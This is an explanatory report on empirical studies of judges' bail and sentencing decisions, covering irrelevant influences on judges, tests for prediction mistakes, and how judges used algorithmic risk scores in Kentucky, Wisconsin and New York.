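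Srinivasan found that judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, gave other defendants sentences that were 97 days longer in the 10 days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, a 13% increase over the average. This is the reverse of a contrast effect, in which a burglary would seem mild after a murder and get a shorter sentence.

Srinivasan's data cover 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges between 2011 and 2022. He compared each judge's sentences before and after a murder sentencing with those of judges in the same courthouse who had not sentenced a murderer in that period. This accounts for events that affected the whole courthouse, such as a wave of shootings in the news. To keep one murder sentencing from affecting the baseline for the next, he used only those that came at least 100 days after the judge's previous one. After adjusting for the type of felony and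 the defendant's characteristics, he found that the two groups of judges had given similar sentences beforehand, which makes the later gap more convincing.

The increase was larger for defendants who resembled the murderer. It was 186 days larger for those of the same race than for others, and 211 days larger for those facing more serious felony charges than for those facing lesser ones. Srinivasan thinks this suggests that the murder stays in the judge's mind and that similar defendants remind the judge of it. He thinks the murderer's long sentence may also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it, but he can't rule out other psychological explanations.

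His paper is still a draft, and other researchers have not yet reanalyzed his finding as they did the temperature result, which did not hold up. One weakness is that the most notorious cases in Cook County go to judges who are comfortable with public attention, and his data don't identify those cases. Comparing each judge's sentences with that judge's earlier ones removes much, but not all, of this problem.

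The asylum and murder results also show how hard it is to predict how one case will affect the next. A bail judge who has just dealt with a violent defendant might treat the next one more harshly, because violence is still on their mind, or more gently, because the next one seems harmless by comparison. We can't know which without a study of bail hearings.

### How much the influences explain

Each of these influences explains very little of the variation in decisions. The first three figures below come from Ludwig and Mullainathan. The others are calculated from the sizes of the effects, and those for football and murder are rough upper limits.

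| Influence | Decision | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Photo score | Bail | 3.3% |
| Heavy-faced | Bail | 0.4% |
| Well-groomed | Bail | 0.2% |
| Football result, applicant without a lawyer | Asylum | at most about 0.2% |
| Recent murder sentencing | Felony sentence | at most about 0.1% |
| Judge's previous decision | Asylum | about 0.03% |

An influence can explain a small share of the variation in decisions and still matter. The photo score explains only 3.3%, yet detention rates differed by about 20 percentage points between its top and bottom quarters. Most of the variation in a yes-or-no decision is hard to explain, because even a defendant with a 30% chance of jail ends up either in jail or out of it. In New York, release rates differed by 22 percentage points between the most lenient and the strictest of five groups of judges. The five groups' release rates nevertheless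 imply that leniency explained a little under 3% of the variation in release there.

The influences from outside the case are much weaker. Srinivasan estimates that the murder effect applies to about 6% of defendants at any time, so it adds only about 6 days to the average sentence. Dozens of influences as strong as the football results would together explain only a few percent of the variation. Studies of this kind have identified only a small part of the noise in judges' decisions, and they found most of it in courts that don't deal with bail.

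Chen argues that irrelevant influences matter most when the judge has no strong preference either way. Suppose a bail judge jails anyone whose risk he estimates at above 30%, and a bad mood adds 2 points to every estimate. The mood sends only those defendants to jail whose risk he would otherwise have put between 28% and 30%. Its average effect can therefore be tiny even though it determines whether the few defendants near the threshold go home.

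## Later tests of judges' errors and private knowledge

Kleinberg and colleagues mostly measured New York's judges as a group, so their results don't show how many individual judges misjudge risk, or whether a few know something useful that isn't in the court file. Two later studies examined judges individually, using real bail decisions. Much of the research comparing risk tools with people relies instead on volunteers recruited online, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions.

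In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan tests whether any preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. If none could, he concludes that the judge makes systematic prediction mistakes. His test does not assume that all judges have the same aims or equally good private information, assumptions he argues Kleinberg and colleagues had to make because they pooled judges.

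### A test that allows for any private information

Rambachan assumes that a judge jails people whose risk, as the judge sees it, is above some threshold. The threshold can be anywhere, and the judge can know anything about the defendant. But if the judge's beliefs are accurate, the people released from any group must on average be below the threshold, and the people jailed from any group must be above it. For any two groups A and B that face the same threshold,

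failure rate of those released from A ≤ threshold ≤ failure rate of those jailed from B, had they gone free

Nobody knows the last number, so Rambachan uses the highest value it could have, which he works out from the cases of more lenient judges.

Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants who have never missed a court date and 100 who have missed several.

| | Never missed a date | Missed several |
|---|---|---|
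| Released | 80 | 50 |
| Released, and failed | 4 (5%) | 20 (40%) |
| Jailed | 20 | 50 |

Lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants who have never missed a court date, and 5 of those 95 fail. Even if the 5 they jail would also have failed, at most 10 in 100 would fail if everyone were released. This judge jailed 20 of every 100 such defendants, and 4 of the 80 released failed, so at most 6 of the 20 jailed, or 30%, would have failed. Yet 40% of the people the judge released from the other group failed. To make both decisions, the judge would need a risk threshold that is both at least 40% and at most 30%, which is impossible. Private information could explain why the judge picked those 20 out of the 100, but it can't raise their failure rate above 30%.

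Preferences could still explain the decisions. Suppose the defendants with several missed dates are all young and the others are all older. The judge may think that jail does more harm to the young, and apply a threshold of 50% to them and 25% to everyone else. The researcher has to list the features that may change the threshold, and compare only defendants who share them. If the list included every recorded feature, no decision would count as a mistake. The test also needs lenient judges, because their decisions help limit the possible answers to how many jailed defendants would have fled if released. Without that limit, the judge might have jailed only people who were certain to flee, and the test would find no mistakes.

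This makes the test very easy to pass. Suppose everyone in a group has a 10% risk of failing and a judge jails 20 of 100 at random. Of the 80 released, 8 fail. Lenient judges release 90, of whom 9 fail. The 10 they jail might all have failed if released, so the total for the group could be as high as 19 in 100. Subtracting the 8 who failed under the first judge leaves up to 11 of the 20 people that judge jailed, or 55%. The judge would fail the test only if people released from some other group failed more than 55% of the time. Judges who pass may therefore still be poor at judging risk.

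### New York's 25 busiest judges

An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022), details the New York results. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, adds more estimates. Both use the court records from the 2018 study, limited to Black and white defendants, and test the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each.

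Even with every feature reduced to a yes or no, the records contained 134,062 different combinations, with about four cases each. The researchers therefore sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, using a model trained on people other judges had released. They then compared the people each judge released from the five riskier groups with the people that judge jailed from the five safer ones.

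| Features that may change the judge's threshold | Judges who fail, each tested alone | Judges who fail, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction accounts for running 25 tests by keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The headline finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes comes from the lowest of these figures, 5 of 25 judges, and may not hold for the other 240 judges in the data. The 20% is the share of judges who make such mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misinterpreted it as how much more accurate algorithms would be than judges.

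The last row looks odd, because allowing judges a wider range of preferences should make the test harder to fail. This is probably because the researchers sorted defendants into new risk groups for each version of the test, so the rows don't compare exactly the same people.

The choice of outcome matters more. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrests along with missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they treated missed dates, non-violent re-arrests and violent re-arrests as separate outcomes, the figure was 20% again. In another version, which compared release on recognizance with setting bail, at least 32% failed. Those failures could reflect mistakes about what defendants can pay or about who will flee, and the test doesn't separate the two.

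### Too little difference between safe and risky defendants

For every judge who failed, the largest violation involved the two safest or two riskiest of the ten groups. When the researchers tested only the middle six groups, every judge passed. This is only weak evidence that judges handle ordinary cases well, because the risks in those groups are so similar that a judge who decided at random might also pass.

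Rambachan also estimated how the beliefs of the judges who failed the test differ from the true risks. Suppose the safest group has a true risk of 20% and the riskiest has 80%. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and 4, a ratio of 16. A judge who acts as if the risks were 33% and 67% is using odds of 0.5 and 2, a ratio of only 4. Rambachan's measure divides the judge's ratio by the true one, which gives 0.25 here. A value below 1 means the judge underreacts to risk. Wherever the New York results were conclusive, the measure was below 1.

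The estimate groups defendants by overall risk, so it doesn't identify which facts judges neglect. But it is consistent with the earlier finding about the current charge. A judge who looks mainly at the charge and pays little attention to a long list of missed court dates would underestimate how much defendants differ in risk.

Of the largest violations, 75% involved Black defendants when the threshold could vary with race and age, and 93% did when it could vary with race and felony charge. The 75% figure may be flawed, because a check that lenient and strict judges had similar caseloads failed for young Black defendants. The check passed for every group defined by race and felony charge, so this problem does not affect the 93% figure.

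Rambachan and Ludwig then estimated what share of a failing judge's cases they would have to set aside before some threshold could explain the rest. With race and age on the list, the median was 31% and the range was 6% to 42%. These estimates include judges who failed only before the correction, so a few may be false alarms. The researchers also estimated that the median judge's mistakes did as much harm, by that judge's own values, as about 10 missed court dates per 100 defendants. This figure converts all the harm, including that of jailing people needlessly, into missed court dates. It can't be a forecast of how many missed dates better predictions would prevent, because New York's judges had only about 11 per 100 defendants to begin with.

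The result depends most on the list of features that may change the threshold. For example, judges may be lenient toward parents, but the records don't show which defendants are parents. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that this would undermine their conclusion only if the same circumstance made jail seem more harmful and also made the defendant more likely to miss court. A single parent who can't find childcare on the day of a hearing might be such a case. It seems unlikely that there were enough such defendants to explain the results for all five judges, but the data can't rule it out.

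### When replacing a judge helps

Finding that a judge makes mistakes doesn't settle whether an algorithm would do better in all of that judge's cases. To compare them, Rambachan had to decide how much harm it does to jail someone who would have come to court. If that harm is *u* times the harm of a missed date, a rule should release anyone whose risk *p* satisfies

*p* < *u*(1 − *p*), or *p* < *u*/(1 + *u*)

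For many values of *u*, Rambachan compared the worst outcomes consistent with the data under the judges' decisions and under the rule. For most values, using the rule in place of the failing judges' decisions in every case improved the worst-case outcome. But when *u* was between 0.3 and 0.8, which corresponds to risk thresholds between 23% and 44%, full replacement did no better than the judges or did worse. These were the values at which the rule released about as many people as the judges did. Across all his comparisons, full replacement sometimes made the worst-case outcome as much as 25% worse.

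He then replaced the failing judges only in the two safest and two riskiest groups, where they made their largest mistakes. This did at least as well as the judges for every value of *u*, and up to 20% better for some. Replacing judges who had passed the test could do harm. Rambachan attributes this to judges' useful private information about defendants in the middle risk groups. That is possible, but he compared worst cases, so some of the apparent harm may come from uncertainty about the people judges jailed.

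Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and critic of such tools, told Courthouse News that whom to jail is a philosophical and political question, and that it is hard to write an algorithm when people don't agree on the answer. Rambachan's results partly support her, since the case for replacing judges entirely depends on *u*, which is a matter of values, although the case for replacing them only at the extremes does not, at least if missed court dates and needless jailing are the only harms that count. Rambachan and Ludwig expect judges to keep the final decision, with such tools as an aid. They also caution that their data predate New York's bail reform, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

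### Judges who overrule a risk tool

New York's judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who were given a risk score and could overrule it. An earlier version of the paper (2023) describes the setting, an unnamed big city in the mid-Atlantic region that adopted such a tool sooner than most other American courts did. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

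The tool used a simple points system to score each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of re-arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 for re-arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those people and jailed 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing.

The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing generally took less than five minutes, with the defendant on video from the jail. So the judges' private information came mostly from facts in the report that the tool doesn't use, such as homelessness, a missing phone number or a staff member's warning about mental illness, and little of it came from the defendant's manner.

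Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, and 16% of those released might miss court or be re-arrested, which the researchers call misconduct. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have had a misconduct rate of 14%, the judge's departures from the tool's ranking raised the rate by 2 percentage points. A more lenient judge who followed the ranking would have the same misconduct rate as the tool.

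Judges had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. For defendants below each score, they fitted a line relating judges' release rates to the misconduct rates of the defendants they released, then extended it to a release rate of 100%. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had used the same method for racial groups.

By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, judges' decisions led to 2.4 points more misconduct than the tool's ranking would have. The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

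The comparison with random release is the less reliable of the two. The researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, while the actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. But even the most lenient judges jailed a few people. If those judges released 95% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 14.7%, a rate of about 39% among the remaining 5% would bring the rate for all defendants to 15.9%. The average judge would then be no worse than random. A rate that high is plausible for people whom even lenient judges won't release.

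The comparison with the tool is more robust because it depends less on the riskiest defendants, and at lower risk scores at least one judge usually released everyone. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and bounded the remaining outcomes, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

The tool also wasn't hard to beat. The roughly 80% of defendants it recommended releasing had an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%, less than a percentage point below the rate for all defendants. A model built like New York's did slightly better than the tool and better than 95% of judges.

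Angelova and colleagues also had to assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there required. The kind of misconduct judges cared about most made little difference to the results, which were similar for missed court dates, re-arrests and violent re-arrests taken separately. When the researchers weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

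### What the better judges do differently

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, but the estimates are too noisy to identify them. To study the differences, the researchers put a judge in the high-skill group if the probability that the judge did worse than the tool was below 90%. Some of these judges probably did do worse, but the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's. The low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above the tool's.

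The differences between judges seem to be lasting. If a judge's predicted misconduct rate relative to the tool was 1 point higher based on the first half of their cases, it was about 0.7 points higher in the second half, a pattern that luck alone wouldn't produce.

The two groups overruled the tool about equally often and treated the recorded features in nearly the same way. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This result could be due to chance, because it is only just statistically significant and the researchers tested several characteristics.

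The groups did differ in how they used private information. The researchers built a predicted judge for each group, a model of that group's own decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. Low-skill judges did worse than their model, so departing from their usual treatment of a record made their decisions worse. High-skill judges did better than their model, apparently because they knew when a case called for an exception.

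The written reports contain some clues about what the judges knew. Low-skill judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They gave less weight to staff warnings that did help predict misconduct, such as a warning that the defendant was a threat to others. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges said they put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The survey is small, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

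Low-skill judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, the high-skill judges' results may come partly from better managing the people they released, and not only from better choosing whom to release.

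Some judges, at least in this city, also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point for white defendants.

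Low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points after such a case, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. The gap between the groups is nearly twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Angelova and colleagues call the drop an overreaction because it mostly affected low-risk defendants and soon wore off. Also, a different judge had usually released the person in the violent case, so the case was rarely evidence of the judge's own mistake.

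### Why one study finds 20% and the other 90%

Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions no private information or permitted preference could explain, while Angelova and colleagues count every judge estimated to have done worse than the tool, even slightly. A judge half a point worse than the tool is therefore part of Angelova and colleagues' 90% but could easily pass Rambachan's test. The studies also cover different cities, and only one set of judges was given the tool's scores.

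They rely on different assumptions, too, as does the contraction method of the 2018 study.

| | Kleinberg and colleagues (contraction) | Rambachan | Angelova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges hear similar cases | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Judges use private information equally well | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A judge applies one threshold to all defendants | Needed | Needed only among defendants who share the listed features | Needed |
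| Outcomes for jailed defendants | Not needed | Upper limits | Estimates from an extended line |

Rambachan makes the weakest assumptions about judges, so his 20% figure is the hardest to dispute, but it is also the least informative about a typical judge. The 90% figure describes typical judges better if the estimates for jailed defendants are roughly right.

In New York, the algorithm outperformed each of the 25 busiest judges, but a few of the city's judges may still have been as good as the best ones in the mid-Atlantic city. In their 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in jailed defendants' outcomes from those of similar released defendants. This would have favoured the algorithm over any judge who was good at spotting people who would flee, so the comparison may not have revealed that skill.

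## What happened when courts gave judges risk scores

Courts have mostly given judges risk scores as advice, and the results have fallen far short of the gains Kleinberg and colleagues simulated. According to *Man and machine*, the 2026 review, these tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Kentucky makes the score compulsory

Kentucky has used formal risk assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The version that took effect in March 2011 gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but didn't have to.

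In June 2011 a new state law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The actual rise was 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but the comparison is rough because those two rates cover all defendants in the underlying study, by Megan Stevenson. Stevenson found that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose along with releases. Racial disparities in detention did not change once she allowed for different trends across the state.

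Kentucky's law was meant to make judges much more lenient, so it did not directly test re-ranking, which changes who goes to jail but not how many. About 90% of defendants qualified for release without money bail, but judges had been granting it to only 32%. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4 instead of below 14. If judges release more people, failures will usually rise even when the tool ranks defendants well.

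### A recommendation without new information

Kentucky's judges could already ask for a defendant's risk level before the law changed, so researchers can use the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) does this with about 131,000 cases, comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release terms without money bail became about 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%. That increase is much larger than the 4 points Stevenson found, probably in part because many of these defendants would otherwise have paid their bail and gone home.

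Some of the 15 points may come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. To remove that effect, Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-off score of 14. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the cut-off than for those just above it. But defendants above the cut-off were also labeled "high risk", and more of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so she subtracted that earlier gap and got 6.2. She then estimated that judges had considered the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% left an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, on a base of 16%.

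The effect also appeared among people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. They were obviously low-risk, so the risk level gave judges almost no new information. Judges had waived money bail for 66% of them before the law, and the recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks that recommendations reduce the blame judges expect if something goes wrong. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 3 to the harm of jailing someone and a weight of 10 to the blame for releasing someone who then misses court. The judge will release people whose risk of missing court is below 3/10, or 30%. If the legislature recommended release, the judge can share the blame, so its weight might fall to 6. The threshold then rises to 3/6, or 50%, and the judge will release someone with a 40% risk whom they would otherwise have jailed, even though their estimate of the risk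 hasn't changed. The results fit this account, but Albright did not measure blame directly, and a judge who wanted to do what the legislature asked would have behaved the same way.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendations helped white defendants more, making release terms without money bail 17.5 percentage points more common for them and 9.4 points more common for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. The overall gap between the races was 9.3 points. It would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed every recommendation, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

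This seems to conflict with Stevenson's finding on race, but she measured detention rather than bail terms and accounted for regional trends. If judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendations more often, the statewide racial gap would grow even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently.

### Release without a judge

Kentucky later removed judges from some decisions. Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in a programme that automatically released people with low risk scores who were charged with certain non-violent misdemeanours. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) compared these defendants with others in the same county who did not qualify.

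Release on recognizance rose by 50 percentage points, and the hours that eligible defendants spent in jail fell by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points and re-arrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in re-arrests could be due to chance. The programme spared defendants 26 days in jail for each additional missed date. Its effect was large because no judge could override it. Like the 2011 law, it reduced time in jail but increased missed court dates.

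The programme also bears on an assumption in the New York simulation, that people freed from jail would come to court as reliably as similar released people, some of whom had posted bail. Albright estimated that when Kentucky stopped asking for money bail, 12% of the affected people who would otherwise have come to court missed a date. Having money at stake brings some people back, so the simulation may understate missed court dates among people released without money bail. The effect could be weaker in New York, where defendants can pay a bondsman a fee that they lose whether or not they come to court. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants or their families put up the whole amount and get it back only if the defendant meets the conditions of release.

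### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest test so far of whether risk scores improve a judge's decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised access to the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that more than 40 counties use. It adds up whole-number points for nine risk factors, weighted using data from 750,000 past cases. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

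*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data, found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The scores may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. They had no substantial effect on racial differences.

A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), examined whether the decisions were correct. It counted cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the defendant misbehaved. The scores did not make the judge more accurate. Following the tool's recommendations automatically would generally have produced less accurate decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the scores.

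Nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation still makes it possible to compare the judge's errors. Here is an invented example with 100 defendants in each half of the trial.

| | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 70 | 74 |
| Misbehaved | 14 | 15 |
| Behaved well | 56 | 59 |

Let *N* be the number in each 100 who would behave well on a signature bond. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because cases were assigned by chance. The judge needlessly set cash bail for *N* − 56 people without the scores and *N* − 59 with them, which is 3 fewer whatever *N* is. The other kind of error rose by 1, so the scores prevented 2 errors per 100 people overall. The same calculation doesn't work for the tool's own recommendations, because the outcome is missing when the tool recommends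 a signature bond and the judge sets cash bail. The researchers could therefore only calculate a range for the tool's errors.

### Why Dane County and New York differ

The New York algorithm outperformed judges, but the Wisconsin tool did not. One reason is that the New York model used about fifty variables and could find combinations of features that Wisconsin's nine-item points system can't represent. The Wisconsin trial was also small, with about 1,900 cases in these analyses against 110,938 test cases in New York, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

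The two studies also measure error differently. The New York study compared the algorithm with judges who jailed the same number of people, so only the ranking mattered. In Dane County, the tool's measured error also depended on how often it recommended cash bail. Suppose it flags ten people who each have a 40% risk. Cash bail for all ten would be right for about four and needless for about six. If both kinds of error count equally, it is better to give all ten a signature bond, even if they are the ten riskiest people in the court. A tool can therefore rank people well and still make more errors than a more lenient judge.

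That may have happened here. The 2020 analysis suggested that the tool's recommendations were too severe unless the county considered missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in just over 30% of cases.

The trial is good evidence that this tool's advice didn't help in this court, but much weaker evidence about what a better model or a tool with a less severe cut-off could do.

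### New York's new assessment

New York City's courts replaced their 2003 checklist in November 2019, according to Fox and Peterson's *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (2020). Judges had received the old checklist as a sheet of paper in their case packets, according to *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) by ideas42, a behavioural design organisation. ideas42 worked on the replacement and wanted to make sure that judges would use it. It names Crime Lab New York as another partner, part of the University of Chicago Crime Lab, for which Rambachan and Ludwig later wrote their report on judges' mistakes. The new tool is still a points system, not the 2018 study's algorithm. It scores people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to return to court.

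Less than two months later, the state's bail reform took effect. It ended bail and pretrial detention in more than nine in ten misdemeanour and non-violent felony cases, according to the Center for Court Innovation. It also created a presumption of release and let judges order supervised release for any charge. Under supervised release, staff keep in contact with the defendant.

Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York's Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) reports findings from a Data Collaborative for Justice study on how often judges across New York State set bail or ordered jail before and after bail reform.

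| Charge | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 15% | 5% |
| Non-violent felony | 55% | 29% |
| Violent felony | 71% | 55% |

From 2020 to 2024, judges detained people in nearly 75,000 fewer cases than they would have under 2019 practices. The tool accounts for little of this drop, because the law forbade bail in most of these cases and the figures cover the whole state, while the tool is used only in the city. Comparing the city before and after the tool was introduced can't isolate its effect either, because the reform and then the pandemic followed so closely.

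### How often New York's judges follow it

The most recent detailed figures come from *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a Data Collaborative for Justice report on 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release on recognizance in 88% of cases, and judges granted it in 63%. Judges departed from the assessment's recommendations most often when the charge was a violent felony.

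| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted it when recommended | Judges imposed conditions when the tool advised against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

How often judges followed the recommendations also depended on where the arrest took place. For non-violent felonies, judges followed a release recommendation 72% of the time in the Bronx but only 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. As in Kentucky, agreement fell over time. In violent felony cases, judges followed 44% of release recommendations in early 2020, before the pandemic, but only 33% by the end of that year.

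Judges departed from release recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, they granted it to 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. They set bail for 44% of the Black defendants, 39% of the Hispanic defendants and 29% of the white defendants. The tool had recommended release at almost the same rate for all three groups.

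After Goh and colleagues controlled for charge, criminal history, housing and other factors, the 17-point gap between Black and white defendants shrank to 9 points. Some of the remaining 9 points could reflect the seriousness of the charge, because the data had only broad categories, one of which combined robbery with homicide. The other 8 points arose because judges were harsher on people with old warrants, convictions or unstable housing, and more Black defendants had these. Goh and colleagues call this overrating, since the tool's score already reflected those facts. That is partly fair, but a person with an old warrant usually has a lower score even within the group recommended for release, and people with lower scores miss court somewhat more often.

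Gun cases show the clearest sign of a mistake. When the tool recommended release, judges granted it in 48% of violent felony assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapon cases. Yet people charged with felony weapons offences are more likely than others to come to court, and the 2018 study's formula also gave gun charges a lower risk. Judges may be thinking about danger, which the law still doesn't allow them to use as a reason for bail. But the law does require them to consider a history of using or possessing firearms, and since 2022 that requirement has applied in every case.

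The tool's recommendations also accommodate judges' worries about the charge. For some middling scores, it recommends release for people charged with a misdemeanour but not for those charged with a violent felony, although the latter are more likely to return to court if released.

Goh and colleagues argue that judges impose bail and supervision on many people who would have returned anyway. Among people who were recommended for release and whom judges released before trial, 90% attended every court date. This figure leaves out people who stayed in jail, so the rate for everyone recommended for release could be lower. The data also don't show whether judges looked at the score, and a judge who never reads it will still agree with it most of the time in misdemeanour cases.

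### Why the gains shrink in court

Re-ranking defendants by risk reduces missed court dates without increasing detention only if judges accept both halves of each swap. Suppose a tool recommends ten swaps, each detaining one defendant and releasing another, and the judge accepts all ten detentions but only three of the releases. Missed court dates will fall, but the jail will hold seven more people. New York judges showed this pattern in felony cases, where they agreed with the tool far more often when its recommendation was against release.

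Angelova and colleagues found that few judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied knew which recommendations to ignore, so overrides could make decisions worse.

Judges also have their own reasons to lean towards jail. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the public can see which judge let them go, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A tool can reduce judges' fear of blame when it recommends release, as it seems to have done in Kentucky, and add to it when it doesn't. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later killed someone. Critics objected partly that the bail did not fit the person's risk assessment. Elections have a similar effect. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election were much more likely just before the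 vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

Some tools also barely distinguish between defendants. Kentucky's gave 90% of them the same recommendation. In New York, nearly half of all defendants in the 2021–2023 data had the top score of 25, so the tool can't help a judge choose among them. It does identify the defendants most likely to miss court, whose cases give judges the most trouble. Fewer than half of those who scored 11 or lower attended every court date.

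The New York tool predicts well by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.796 for cases from 2022 and 2023, compared with 0.707 for the algorithm in the 2018 study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different years and judges released a different mix of people after the reform. But poor predictions are unlikely to explain the low rate at which judges follow release recommendations in felony cases. Goh and colleagues want the city to train judges in what the tool measures and to keep sending them evidence of how well it works.
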